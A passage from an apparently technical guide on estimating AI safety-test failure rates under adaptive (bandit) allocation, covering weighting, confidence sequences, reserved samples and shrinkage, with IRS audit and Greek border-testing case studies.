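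With perfect predictions, the variance falls to (*w*₁²σ₁²/π₁ + … + *w*ₖ²σₖ²/πₖ)/*n*. This is the stratified estimator's formula with *n*πₕ in place of the number of runs in group *h*, so Neyman allocation is again the best division of the budget, as Hait notes.

When failures are rare, adding predictions barely lowers the standard error. In the row with a 5% minimum, even perfect predictions lower it only from 1.094 to 1.087 points, because a predicted failure rate of 1% hardly differs from the zero that plain weighting implicitly uses. Predictions help much more when a tester weights the passes, since many benchmarks report the share of safe conversations. Weighting the passes and subtracting the result from 100% would give a standard error of 9.7 points in the same row, because nearly every run would then contribute a fluctuating weight. The augmented estimator gives the same answer whether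 the tester weights passes or failures, and even a crude prediction of a 2% failure rate for every stratum brings the error back to about 1.1 points.

A surrogate that predicts individual cases could reduce the error further. The tester would subtract the surrogate's prediction for each case from that case's result, and use the surrogate's average prediction for each stratum in the first bracket.

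### Why normal intervals can still fail

An unbiased estimate can still have an invalid confidence interval. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that the estimate follows a normal distribution. Hadad and colleagues show how this assumption can fail, using two arms with identical, normally distributed results. Each arm gets half of the runs in the first half of the test, and then the arm with the higher average gets 90% of the runs in the second half.

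The first arm's later results have weights of about 1.1 if it looked better early on by chance, and 10 if it looked worse. In the second case, the standard error of its estimate is about twice as large. The estimate therefore follows a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The problem remained in simulated tests with a million runs each. Calculating the standard error from the data does not fully solve it, because the same chance early results affect both the estimate and its standard error.

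Ordinary confidence intervals are acceptable if the selection probabilities soon become constant and testing continues long afterwards. Hadad and colleagues consider this rare in practice, because people use adaptive designs when the budget is small.

Their repair multiplies each augmented result by an additional weight before averaging. In the simplest version, the weight is √π, the square root of the selection probability. A result with a selection probability of 1% then counts ten times as much as one with a probability of 100%, instead of a hundred times as much. Every run also contributes about equally to the variance of the weighted sum, whether its stratum looked good or bad early on. A second version, called two-point allocation, further reduces the influence of low-probability results. It treats the current selection probability as the chance that the algorithm will keep favouring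 the stratum. The tester has to divide by the sum of the additional weights, which depends on the results, and this reintroduces a small bias that disappears as the test gets longer.

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on three arms whose averages were equal, slightly different or very different, using Thompson sampling to choose the arm for each run. Each arm's minimum selection probability for run number *t* was *t*^(−0.7)/3, or about 0.3% at run 1,000. The tests had up to 100,000 runs, and the researchers repeated them 100,000 times.

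The augmented estimator without additional weights was unbiased but had large errors and wide intervals. Normal intervals around the plain averages contained the true value far too rarely when the arms were equal or nearly equal. With the adaptive weights, the intervals had roughly the right coverage, and two-point allocation gave the narrower ones. The plain average still often had a smaller squared error, particularly when the arms differed a lot, so a tester who needs only a point estimate may prefer it despite its bias.

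In the longest tests with very different arms, the worst arm had only about 50 runs, and the normal approximation still worked. The simulated results varied continuously over a range of two units, so even a few were informative. This result does not apply to a stratum with a failure rate of 1%, where 50 runs contain no failures 60% of the time. The theory also requires that the selection probabilities do not shrink too fast and that the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference (2021)* extends normal intervals to selection rules that also use the features of each case, provided that no probability reaches zero.

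### Weighted results in a confidence sequence

A tester who wants to stop early can bet on the weighted results. To test the claim that the overall failure rate is 1%, they might multiply their imaginary money after each run by

1 + 4 × (weighted result − 0.01)

A pass multiplies the money by 0.96, as in the earlier bet on one stratum. A failure in the first stratum, chosen with 35% probability, has a weight of 2 and multiplies the money by about 9. A failure in the fifth stratum, chosen with 50% probability, has a weight of 0.02 and multiplies the money by only 1.04, because that stratum represents so few users. If the overall failure rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 1 under any allocation rule with known, positive probabilities, so the game is fair.

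As before, making this bet against every possible rate gives the lower limit of a confidence sequence. For the upper limit, the tester does the same with weighted passes. At the usual threshold of 20, each limit has a 5% error probability, so a two-sided 95% interval needs a threshold of 40. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences (2021)* introduced this construction for a fixed selection rule. Waudby-Smith and colleagues proved that it also works when the rule changes with the results, and added predictions to it.

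The largest weight need not be known in advance, because a large weight can only increase the winnings, and the loss from a weighted result of zero does not depend on the weights. This helps when a rule rarely selects one small group. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which most patients have a one in five chance of receiving the new treatment, but a few high-risk patients have a one in a thousand chance. The weights are mostly 5 but occasionally 1,000, so an interval based on the largest weight would be much too wide.

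Adding predictions can make the augmented value negative when a result falls below its prediction, and a large weight could then bankrupt the tester. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore cap the predictions. A higher cap removes more variance but forces the tester to make smaller bets. In their simulations with easily predictable results, intervals with predictions were wider at first and narrower in long tests. Predictions matter most for the upper limit, where the tester weights passes, and this is the limit regulators care about most. The tester would need to run simulations to find out whether 1,000 runs are enough for predictions to narrow the interval.

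Early stopping can bias the estimated failure rate, although the interval remains valid. A tester who stops at the first failure reports too high a rate on average, even with correct weights, because the number of tests, *n*, depends on the results.

### Separate runs

The tester can also estimate rates from separate runs instead of correcting the adaptive ones. A *reserved sample*, which the tester sets aside in advance and draws by a fixed random plan, gives unbiased rates whatever the bandit algorithm does with the rest of the budget. It also avoids the winner's curse if the tester uses only the adaptive runs to choose which stratum to report as the worst. But like any sample drawn by population weight, it includes few runs from small groups. The fifth stratum would get about two out of 200.

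*Fresh confirmation runs* are new runs in the strata that looked worst. In the earlier example of five strata that all fail 5% of the time, the worst-looking one had an average observed rate of 9.2% after 40 runs each. If the tester makes 100 new runs there and reports only those, the average is 5%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Three conditions apply:

- The tester fixes the number of new runs beforehand, so that early stopping cannot bias the rate.
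- Every run uses a new profile and request from the stratum. Repeating the conversations that failed would measure the failure rate of those conversations.
- The tester reports every stratum that they retested. Reporting only the highest of several confirmed rates brings back the winner's curse.

Confirmation runs do not help with a dangerous stratum that looked safe in the first phase, and they are not enough on their own to estimate the overall failure rate.

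Nie and colleagues tried a form of *data splitting* in which they drew twice from an arm each time the algorithm chose it. The algorithm received only the first draw, and the researchers estimated the arm's average from the second. The estimate is unbiased but uses half the data.

### Conditional likelihood and shrinkage

Nie and colleagues' own method, the *conditional maximum likelihood estimator*, uses all the data. It looks for the averages that make the observed results most probable, given the exact choices the algorithm made. This accounts for the fact that a low early average was one reason an arm got few runs. In tests with two or five arms and 8 to 40 draws, between 2% and 18% of the original bias remained.

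**Squared error after correction in the tests by Nie and colleagues, with plain averages as 100%**

| Allocation rule | Data splitting | Inverse-probability weighting | Conditional likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| lil'UCB | 101–112% | not tested | 40–99% |
| Greedy, with a tenth of choices at random | 123–135% | 244–399% | 52–94% |
| Greedy | 107–111% | not tested | 45–89% |

Inverse-probability weighting did badly because the minimum probability of choosing an arm was only 5% with two arms and 2% with five. The results for conditional likelihood are probably too favourable, because the method requires the tester to add random noise to each arm's score during the test, which changes the allocation. With the noise level in these tests and two arms whose true averages were 1.0 and 0.75, the greedy rule would choose the better arm only about 56% of the time once the observed averages were accurate.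 Part of the improvement may therefore come from dividing the runs more evenly, which would also find fewer failures in a safety test. The method also requires knowing the exact allocation rule, and an outsider cannot apply it to a finished test that lacked the noise.

*Shrinkage* moves each stratum's observed failure rate towards a common centre, and moves it further when the stratum has fewer runs. One version adds to each stratum 40 imaginary runs that fail at the average rate across all strata. For the worst-looking of the five equal strata, this lowers the average reported rate from 9.2% to 7.1%, which removes half of the winner's curse.

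But shrinkage also lowers the rates of strata that really are dangerous. In the running example, the unweighted average of the five true rates is 9.6%. If estimates are shrunk toward that average, the fifth stratum's true rate of 30% would appear as 26.6% after 200 runs and 13.7% after ten. Like the Bayesian intervals discussed earlier, shrinkage is accurate only on average over many strata, so the reported rate for a particular group can still be too low.

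The next table compares the methods on the three distortions that population weights leave untouched.

**Which distortions each method removes**

| Method | Adaptive sampling | Early stopping | Choosing the worst-looking stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting, with or without predictions | Removed | Remains | Remains |
| Adaptive weights | Removed in long tests | Remains | Remains |
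| Confidence sequence | Interval valid | Interval valid | Interval valid if the strata split the error probability |
| Reserved sample | Removed | Removed | Removed if other runs determine the choice |
| Fresh confirmation runs | Removed in retested strata | Removed in retested strata | Removed if the tester reports all retested strata |
| Data splitting | Removed | Removed if only the first draws determine when to stop | Removed if only the first draws determine the choice |
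| Conditional likelihood | Mostly removed | Remains | Remains |
| Shrinkage | Reduced on average | Reduced on average | Reduced on average |

For a report on one system, a reserved sample for the overall rate and fresh runs for the worst strata are the easiest to defend, because a reader can check them without knowing how the bandit algorithm works. Weighting is most useful when the budget is too small for separate samples, or when the tester logged the probabilities but did not reserve a sample.

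### What a report has to disclose

Because a raw count of failures means little on its own, a reader needs the following information, besides the population weights and their source:

- The allocation rule, including any minimum probabilities and the date on which the tester fixed it.
- A log with the stratum, the selection probability and the result of every run.
- The number of runs and failures in each stratum, including strata without failures.
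- The stopping rule, and whether the tester followed it.
- The source of each reported rate: adaptive runs, a reserved sample or fresh runs, together with any correction.

Readers can use the log to recalculate the weighted rate and check the probabilities. The weights *w*/π should average about 1 over all runs. In the example with a 5% minimum, the average would lie between 0.8 and 1.2 in about 95% of tests. The recorded probabilities for a stratum should also add up to roughly its number of runs. If they add up to 50 and the stratum has 90 runs, the log does not describe the rule the tester used.

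Drug regulators face a similar problem with adaptive clinical trials, which change course based on interim results. In June 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which prepares common guidelines for these regulators, endorsed a draft guideline called E20. According to the cover note of ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), such designs can speed up drug development without lowering scientific standards. The draft's subjects include control of false positives, suitable estimates of treatment effects, trial integrity and documentation standards, according to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*. In a safety report, the first two correspond to the stopping rule and the source of each estimate.

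E20 appears to still be a draft as of October 2026. The US version, FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), is labeled "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* names a different guideline, on good clinical practice, as newly final and dates the next assembly to 17 and 18 November 2026.

The draft also expects companies to justify their choice of an adaptive design. Drug companies and European industry groups objected that this seems to demand more effort than a conventional design does (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). A safety tester could meet such a demand with fairly little effort by simulating the planned rule and a fixed division of the budget on plausible failure rates and publishing both results before the first run.

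## Can one budget both find failures and measure how common they are?

A reserved sample gives a trustworthy overall failure rate, but the tester can't use its runs to look for failures. In the running example, suppose a steering rule has roughly located the failures and picks the five strata with probabilities of 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 80%. In 1,000 runs it finds about 253 failures, compared with 22 under proportional allocation. But its weighted estimate of the overall rate has a standard error of 1.65 percentage points, compared with 0.45 under proportional allocation.

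About 90% of that variance comes from the first stratum, which gets only about 20 runs. Because it represents 70% of users, each failure there counts 35 times and adds 3.5 points to the estimate. About four tests out of five find no failures in this stratum, so their estimates omit its entire contribution of 0.7 points.

### Splitting the budget

The simplest compromise is to draw 500 runs by population weight and let the steering rule allocate the other 500. The tester then finds about 138 failures and can estimate the overall failure rate from the population-weighted runs alone, with a standard error of 0.64 percentage points.

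The steered half also contains some information about the overall rate. To use it, the tester can toss a coin before each run to decide whether the fixed plan or the steering rule picks the stratum. Each stratum's selection probability is then the average of its probabilities under the plan and the rule, so the first stratum has a probability of 36% instead of 2%. Weighting all 1,000 results by these probabilities lowers the standard error to 0.52 points. A reserved sample alone would need about 750 runs to reach the same standard error.

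The coin toss affects the standard error. If the tester instead calculated a separate estimate from each half and combined them in the best fixed proportions, the standard error would be 0.61 points, because each failure in the first stratum would still count 35 times in the steered half.

**Invented example: what a reserved share of 1,000 runs costs and buys**

| Share drawn by population weight | Expected failures | Standard error from reserved runs only (points) | Standard error from all runs, weighted (points) |
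|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 253 | – | 1.65 |
| 10% | 230 | 1.43 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 207 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 184 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 138 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 100% | 22 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The last row differs slightly between columns because the reserved plan fixes the number of runs in each stratum, while the coin-toss design draws the strata at random.

The first 100 reserved runs reduce the number of failures found by 23 and nearly halve the standard error of the weighted estimate. The last 500 reduce the number found by 116 but lower the standard error by only 0.06 points. Even a small reserved share helps a lot because it limits how large the weights can get. With a 10% share, no weight can exceed ten.

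These figures assume that the steering rule has stopped changing how it allocates runs. A real bandit algorithm spreads its runs more evenly at first, so it would find fewer failures and estimate the overall rate somewhat better. The last column also depends on a correct log of selection probabilities, which isn't needed when using the reserved runs alone.

### Two kinds of tax audit

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has the same two aims: to find unpaid tax and to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, describe how it uses separate audits for each. Each year, its National Research Program audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns, almost line by line. Operational audits go to returns with a high risk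 score and examine specific issues.

The random audits provide the estimate of misreporting and train the model behind the risk score used for the operational audits. The operational audits contribute to neither the estimate nor the model. The random audits are a reserved sample on a national scale, which protects the estimate from the effects of steering. But they are expensive and fall on many honest taxpayers, and the IRS has been under pressure to do fewer of them.

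Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both find failures and measure how common they are. Federal guidance from 2018 called for unbiased estimates of improper payments, with a margin of error of three percentage points at 95% confidence. Later guidance allowed more discretion, but the IRS still prioritized unbiased estimates.

### Adaptive Bin Sampling

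Their method, *Adaptive Bin Sampling* (ABS), audits the riskiest returns outright and draws the others at random with known probabilities. Each year it works as follows:

1. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method selects the returns with the highest predictions. In the best settings these use up 80% of the budget, or 480 of 600 audits.
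3. It transforms the remaining predictions with an increasing function, such as exp(α × prediction). A larger α puts more emphasis on risky returns.
4. It groups returns with similar transformed predictions into strata. Each stratum has to contain at least as many returns as there are audits left to assign, so that it can't run out.
5. It gives each stratum a probability proportional to its average transformed prediction, with an optional minimum such as 2.5% or 5%.
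6. For each remaining audit, it draws a stratum with these probabilities and then an unaudited return within it, all equally likely.
7. After the results arrive, it calculates the estimate and retrains the model on all audits so far.

If *m* audits remain after step 2 and each goes to a given stratum with probability π, then each of the stratum's *N* returns has a selection probability of *m*π/*N*. Suppose 120 audits remain, and a stratum of 5,000 low-risk returns has a probability of 5%. The stratum gets six audits on average, so each return has a 0.12% chance of selection, and each audited return represents about 833 returns.

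The estimated total adds the results from step 2, each counted once because those returns were selected with probability one, to the results from step 6, each divided by its selection probability. This inverse-probability weighting makes the estimate unbiased, even though most of the audits are purely greedy. The national estimate also multiplies each result by the number of taxpayers that the return represents.

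The method keeps the strata and their probabilities fixed within a year. If it recalculated them after every draw, it would be hard to determine the probability that a return ever enters the batch.

### What the audit data showed

Henderson and colleagues tested the method on the random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew. They treated these audits as the whole population of taxpayers. In each simulated year, they used a rule to choose 600 returns from a random 80% of that year's audits, about 11,300 on average. The results became available a year later, so the choices had to be random in the first two years. The researchers repeated the nine-year simulation with 20 different subsets of the data.

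The greedy rule picked the 600 returns with the highest predictions. The optimistic rule added a bonus for returns on which parts of the model disagreed, similar to an upper confidence bound. A third rule was greedy for 90% of its audits and random for the rest. Because these rules give no usable selection probabilities for most returns, the researchers estimated average misreporting from the model's predictions for every return, much like averaging a surrogate's predictions in active testing. For the third rule, they also estimated it from the random audits alone.

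**Extra tax found over nine years, and errors as a share of the true average, from Henderson and colleagues**

| Selection rule | Source of the estimate | Extra tax found | Average error (bias) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Optimistic | Model | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% |
| ABS, version 1 | Weighted audits | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
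| Greedy, 10% random | Model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Greedy, 10% random | Random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| ABS, version 2 | Weighted audits | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Random | Random audits | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Both versions of ABS found over three times as much unpaid tax as random audits and only 5% to 7% less than the greedy rule. Their estimates had almost no bias. The 4.3% for the random audits alone is also due to chance rather than bias, because that rule makes only about 60 random audits a year.

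The model's estimate was off by 16.4% on average under greedy selection, likely because the model was trained mostly on risky returns and then used to predict results for ordinary ones. Making a tenth of the audits random reduced the bias to 6.1%. Some bias remained because the training data still included relatively few ordinary returns.

Henderson and colleagues consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, but the model's biased estimate with 10% random audits was closest to the truth in a typical year. Its combined error from bias and chance was 10.5%, compared with 13% to 15% for a fully random sample and 26.8% and 34.2% for the two versions of ABS. A developer who wants a single best guess for internal use might reasonably prefer the model's estimate.

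The case for ABS is stronger when someone has to rely on the figure without a way to check it. The researchers could measure the model's bias in this test because they knew the true answer, but someone testing a new system can't. Averaging over several years also favours ABS, because its errors are almost entirely random. If the errors in different years were independent, the average of nine yearly estimates from the second version of ABS would have a standard deviation of about 8%, half the greedy rule's bias.

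### Is the complicated method better than a plain reserve?

A simpler way to get an unbiased estimate is to audit some returns at random, audit the rest greedily, and estimate the average from the random ones. Henderson and colleagues tried varying the share of returns audited at random.

**A plain random reserve in the tests by Henderson and colleagues**

| Share of audits at random | Extra tax found | Standard deviation of the estimate |
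|---|---|---|
| 10% | $41.3 million | 37.4% |
| 20% | $38.7 million | 29.9% |
| 40% | $33.1 million | 20.6% |
| 100% | $12.7 million | 14.7% |

The 20% row is the fairest comparison for ABS, because both versions of ABS also chose a fifth of their audits at random. The first version found 7% more tax than the plain reserve, with a slightly higher standard deviation. The second found 5% more, with an 18% lower standard deviation. These gains are useful, but the size of the reserve affected the results much more than the choice between ABS and the plain reserve.

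The gains may also be slightly overstated. The researchers chose the two versions of ABS from 480 combinations of settings, but the greedy rule with random audits had only eight. They made the choice on separate subsets of the data, but each subset contained 80% of the same returns, so the selection could still have inflated ABS's results. When they reused the chosen settings on US census data to find people with high incomes, ABS again had a bias of just over 1%. That test did not include the plain reserve's estimate, so it doesn't show how much ABS improves on it.

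ABS calculates each year's estimate from that year's audits alone. Henderson and colleagues suggest that a model could help it use earlier results without introducing bias. The augmented estimator from the previous section is one way to do this.

### Other lessons from the audits

The greedy rule found the most tax, although it included no deliberate exploration. The returns changed from year to year, and the model's prediction errors led the rule to audit many ordinary returns. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population. A safety tester with five stable strata would get much less accidental exploration.

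The optimistic rule's bonus led to more audits of people with high incomes but did not increase the amount of tax found. The model was most uncertain about these returns, but at least some of that uncertainty probably came from large natural variation that further audits would not remove. Such a bonus is useful only when more runs can reduce the uncertainty it measures.

Thompson sampling had a different problem on the census data. The researchers estimated its selection probabilities by simulating each choice 1,000 times, and about 75% of the estimates were zero. A tester with only five strata can avoid this by running a few thousand simulations and setting a minimum probability, but a tester with thousands of individual cases needs a design such as ABS, whose probabilities can be calculated from a formula.

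Training the risk model on random audits alone lowered the tax found by $1.3 million to $6.2 million over the nine years. Safety testers can likewise use steered runs to improve a surrogate, even if they exclude those runs from the reported failure rate.

Henderson and colleagues also suggest content moderation as an application but did not test it. A platform with too few moderators wants to remove the worst posts and estimate how common violations are. This is closer to AI safety testing than tax auditing is, because a moderator's verdict plays the same role as a grader's.

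### Border testing in Greece

The audit study replayed old data, but Greece used an adaptive system called Eva to decide which arriving travellers to test for the coronavirus. Eva ran at all 40 of the country's points of entry from August to November 2020. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe two goals for it in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*: to catch as many infected travellers without symptoms as possible, and to keep reliable estimates of infection rates by origin for decisions about travel rules.

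In August and September, travellers submitted about 42,000 forms a day, one per household, and Greece could test about 17% of arriving households. About two in 1,000 tests were positive, according to *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues. That rate is a tenth of the overall failure rate in the running example.

Eva's strata were *types* of traveller. Each country of origin was a type, and a weekly regression on recent results split off regions that were clearly riskier than the rest of their country. The regression also included age and gender, but they never proved useful, probably because the form recorded them for only one member of each household. A safety tester could divide strata the same way during a test, as long as each new division applied only to later runs.

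### Estimating rare infections

With 100 tests and an infection rate of 0.2%, there is an 82% chance of no positive result. Raw rates for small types were so noisy that assuming zero infections for every country would have given a smaller average squared error.

Eva therefore used *empirical Bayes*, a form of shrinkage that learns from the data how far to move each estimate. It assumed that the rates of all types under the same travel rules came from one Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The estimate for a type was then

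(*a* + positive tests) / (*a* + *b* + all tests)

The sum *a* + *b* acts as the number of imaginary tests the method adds. It equals *m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1, where *m* is the average rate over the types and *v* is the variance of their true rates. Eva estimated *v* from the test results, removing the variation due to chance. If the true rates differ a lot, *v* is large and the method adds few imaginary tests.

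For example, if the average rate is 0.2% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the formula gives about 500 imaginary tests, one of which is positive. A type with two positives in 100 tests then gets an estimate of 3/600, or 0.5%, instead of the raw 2%. With 20 positives in 1,000 tests, the estimate is 21/1,500, or 1.4%.

The running example's strata differ much more, so the formula would add only about seven imaginary runs to each. After 200 runs, the fifth stratum's 30% rate would be estimated as 29.3%, compared with 26.6% using the earlier example's 40 imaginary runs. But five strata are too few to estimate *v* well, so a tester should not expect the formula to be this accurate in practice.

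### Avoiding blind spots

Infection rates could rise within days, so Eva used only the latest 14 days of results. If it had tested only the types that currently looked worst, it would soon have had no recent data on the others and could have missed an outbreak among them.

Each type therefore had a risk score that combined its estimated infection rate with a bonus for uncertainty. Bastani and colleagues chose this kind of score over Thompson sampling partly because they could explain it to officials. They adjusted the uncertainty so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every 14 days, which they describe as roughly enough to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. This is somewhat optimistic, because by a rough calculation a type with a rate of 0.5% has a 29% chance of producing no more than one positive in 500 tests, which would make it look safe.

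Laboratories took up to two days to return results, and Eva had to plan thousands of tests at the start of each day. Without new results to change the scores, a simple version of the rule would have kept assigning tests to the type with the highest score. Eva therefore updated a type's distribution after each assignment as if the expected result had already come back. For an estimated rate *r*, it added *r* to *a* and 1 − *r* to *b*. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced its uncertainty, so the type's score fell and Eva could assign tests to other types. A safety tester who launches many long conversations at once can use the same method.

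About 40% of Eva's tests went to travellers whom a purely greedy rule would not have tested. The average estimated infection rate among those tested was about 20% lower than it would have been with greedy testing. That figure overstates how much exploring lowered the rate, because the estimates would soon have become less accurate under a greedy rule.

Besides using Eva's estimates to choose whom to test, Greece relied partly on them when it required travellers from ten countries to show a negative test before arrival. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting early on these estimates kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of those Eva detected at the border in the peak season.

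### How many more infections did Eva find?

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have found, and in October 1.36 times as many. *Nature* published the study in 2021. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) also gives the 1.85 figure for the peak season, from an equal comparison with randomly allocated tests.

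The figure for random testing in this comparison is an estimate, because Greece did not carry out those tests. Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health* that they used inverse-probability weighting. For each type of traveller, they multiplied the number of infections Eva found by a traveller's chance of being tested under random testing, divided by the chance under Eva.

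Suppose random testing would test 20% of all arrivals. Eva tests 60% of a risky type and finds 12 infections, so random testing would have found about four. Eva also tests 10% of a safer type and finds two infections, where random testing would again have found about four. In total, Eva found 14 infections, 1.75 times the eight that random testing would have found.

This works because Eva chose travellers at random within each type and point of entry. It ranked the types by a fixed score, as an upper-confidence-bound rule does, but planned each day's tests as a batch, so many types received some tests on the same day.

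The peak figure comes from an estimate that random testing would have found 54.1% as many infections as Eva, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. Within two standard deviations of that estimate, Eva found about 1.4 to 2.7 times as many infections as random testing would have. For October, the range is about 1.05 to 1.9 times, so the advantage is less certain. Bastani and colleagues calculated these standard deviations cautiously, so the true uncertainty may be smaller.

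They also dropped the cases with the largest 2.5% of weights from both totals. This common practice makes the estimate less noisy, but it may slightly favour Eva because it removes cases that random testing would have covered much more often than Eva did.

The advantage shrank in October because fewer travellers arrived and Greece could test about 31% of them, up from 18%. Targeting matters less when the budget covers more of the population, and it has no effect once everyone gets a test.

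In the peak season, Eva also found an estimated 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections per test as rules based on published figures for each country, such as cases or deaths per head. These figures were almost useless for predicting which countries' travellers had high infection rates, perhaps because people who travelled to Greece differed from the general population of their home countries. A safety tester who relies on another system's failure rates, or on general beliefs about who is vulnerable, may have a similar problem.

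### Where safety testing differs

Simulated users are available in any number, whereas Greece could not test more travellers of a type than arrived, and the IRS can audit a return only once. Suppose the tester in the running example had to choose 1,000 of 5,000 real arrivals to test, about the share that Greece could test. Only 50 of the arrivals would belong to the fifth stratum, 200 to the fourth and 500 to the third. Testing all of these and 250 from the second would find about 65 failures, three times as many as random testing. With simulated users, the steering rule at the start of this section finds 253.

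Steering can therefore find many more failures in safety testing, but it can also distort the estimate more, because testers can always run more tests in the riskiest stratum. ABS's first step helps less here for the same reason. Auditing the riskiest returns establishes how much they contribute to the total, but a few hundred runs with simulated users in crisis still leave that stratum's failure rate uncertain. The step is more useful for a fixed list of test cases, although a system whose answers vary can pass a case once and fail it later.

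A tester's population weights are also less certain. The IRS has every tax return and Greece had a form from almost every household, but a tester may have only a rough estimate of the share of users in crisis. If the fifth stratum makes up 2% of users instead of 1%, and the first stratum one percentage point less, the true overall failure rate is 2.5% instead of 2.2%. More runs cannot reduce that 0.3-point error, but a tester who keeps the results by stratum can recalculate the overall rate when better weights become available.

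Infection rates changed daily, but the system under test usually stays the same during a safety test. A tester can therefore keep old results and explore less as the test goes on, so Eva's 40% is a poor guide to how much exploration is necessary. When the developer releases a new version, the old failure rates are only a starting point.

Safety tests also don't inconvenience anyone, unlike audits of honest taxpayers or tests of healthy travellers. In the audit study, 53% of random audits found less than $200 in extra tax, compared with 37% of greedy ones. This gives the IRS a reason to limit random selection, but a safety tester needs to consider only the cost of the runs.

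### How much to reserve

The number of reserved runs should depend mainly on how precise the overall rate has to be. With proportional allocation, a reserved sample needs about

(*w*₁σ₁² + … + *w*ₖσₖ²)/*s*²

runs for a standard error of *s*. In the running example, the sum in brackets is 0.0203. A standard error of one percentage point takes about 200 runs, and half a point takes about 810. Those 810 runs would be most of a budget of 1,000 but only 8% of a budget of 10,000, so no single percentage suits every test. Before the test, the tester can replace the sum with a guess at the overall failure rate, which is slightly larger than the sum when failures are rare.

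In a similar calculation, Henderson and colleagues found that meeting the federal three-point margin would have taken about 975 random audits from each year's 11,300 returns. Their simulation allowed only 600 audits, too few to meet that precision target even if all of them were random.

With 1,000 runs and no fixed precision target, reserving a fifth of the runs is a sensible starting point if the overall rate is for internal use. In the running example, the tester then finds 82% of the failures that the steering rule would find, and the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.70 points. Reserving half is safer for a published rate, because the reserved runs alone then give a standard error of 0.64 points and readers do not have to trust the log of selection probabilities. Reserving much more than half improves the estimate little if errors in the population weights could move the rate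 by 0.3 points.

A tester who plans to report only the reserved runs can do them first and use the results to start the bandit algorithm, much as the IRS trains its risk model on random audits. But with 500 reserved runs, only five would be in the fifth stratum, and there is a 17% chance that all five pass, so the bandit still needs its own minimum number of runs there.

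## When is adaptive allocation not worth it?

A bandit algorithm that gives every stratum a minimum number of runs still needs failures to learn from. Suppose every failure rate in the running example were ten times lower, from 0.1% in the first stratum to 3% in the fifth. A pilot of 20 runs per stratum would then produce no failures 38% of the time. At the original rates, about one in 50,000 such pilots would produce none.

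### Failures too rare to follow

If the pilot finds no failures, Thompson sampling has the same failure-rate distribution for all five strata, so each has a 20% chance of getting the next run. The algorithm in effect allocates runs equally until the first failure appears, which takes about 100 more runs on average. Nearly 40% of the time, that failure comes from one of the four safer strata, and the algorithm then shifts runs away from the riskiest one.

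*Best arm identification in rare events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) studies how to find the best of several options, or "arms", when the events being measured are rare. Its setting is online advertising, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks on an ad. When events are rare, the information each run gives about which arm is best is roughly proportional to the events' probability. If all failure rates fall tenfold, identifying the worst stratum therefore takes about ten times as many runs.

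Their paper uses a lower bound on the average number of runs needed by any method with a fixed maximum error probability. If that maximum is 5%, telling the fifth stratum from the fourth takes at least about 65 runs on average when their rates are 30% and 10%, and at least about 800 when their rates are 3% and 1%. Using 800 runs on these two strata leaves little of a 1,000-run budget for the other three.

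Bhattacharjee and colleagues' algorithm saves computing time by approximating the count of rare events with a Poisson distribution. It ran 6 to 12 times faster than a standard method but needed 1% to 13% more samples. This works well for an advertiser, who can show one more ad at almost no cost. It would raise a safety tester's total costs, because a conversation costs far more than the calculation that chooses it.

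When no failures appear to guide the allocation, a tester can still report an upper limit on each stratum's failure rate. If all 200 runs in a stratum pass, for example, its failure rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Dividing the budget equally gives such a limit for every stratum without an adaptive algorithm.

### Counting near misses

A tester can get more information from each run by recording how close it came to failing. If borderline replies were ten times as common as failures in every stratum, the pilot would contain as many borderline replies as the original example had failures, and a bandit could use them instead of failures to allocate runs.

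Recent work on rare events uses graded scores to estimate the failure rate itself. *Adaptive multilevel splitting*, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains it, replaces one very rare event with a chain of more frequent ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a closely related procedure:

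1. Run a set of random cases and score the severity of each response.
2. Keep the most severe cases, for example the top tenth. The lowest score among them becomes a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these cases, and accept a changed case only if its response still reaches the threshold. Continue until the set is full again.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until it reaches the level that counts as a failure.

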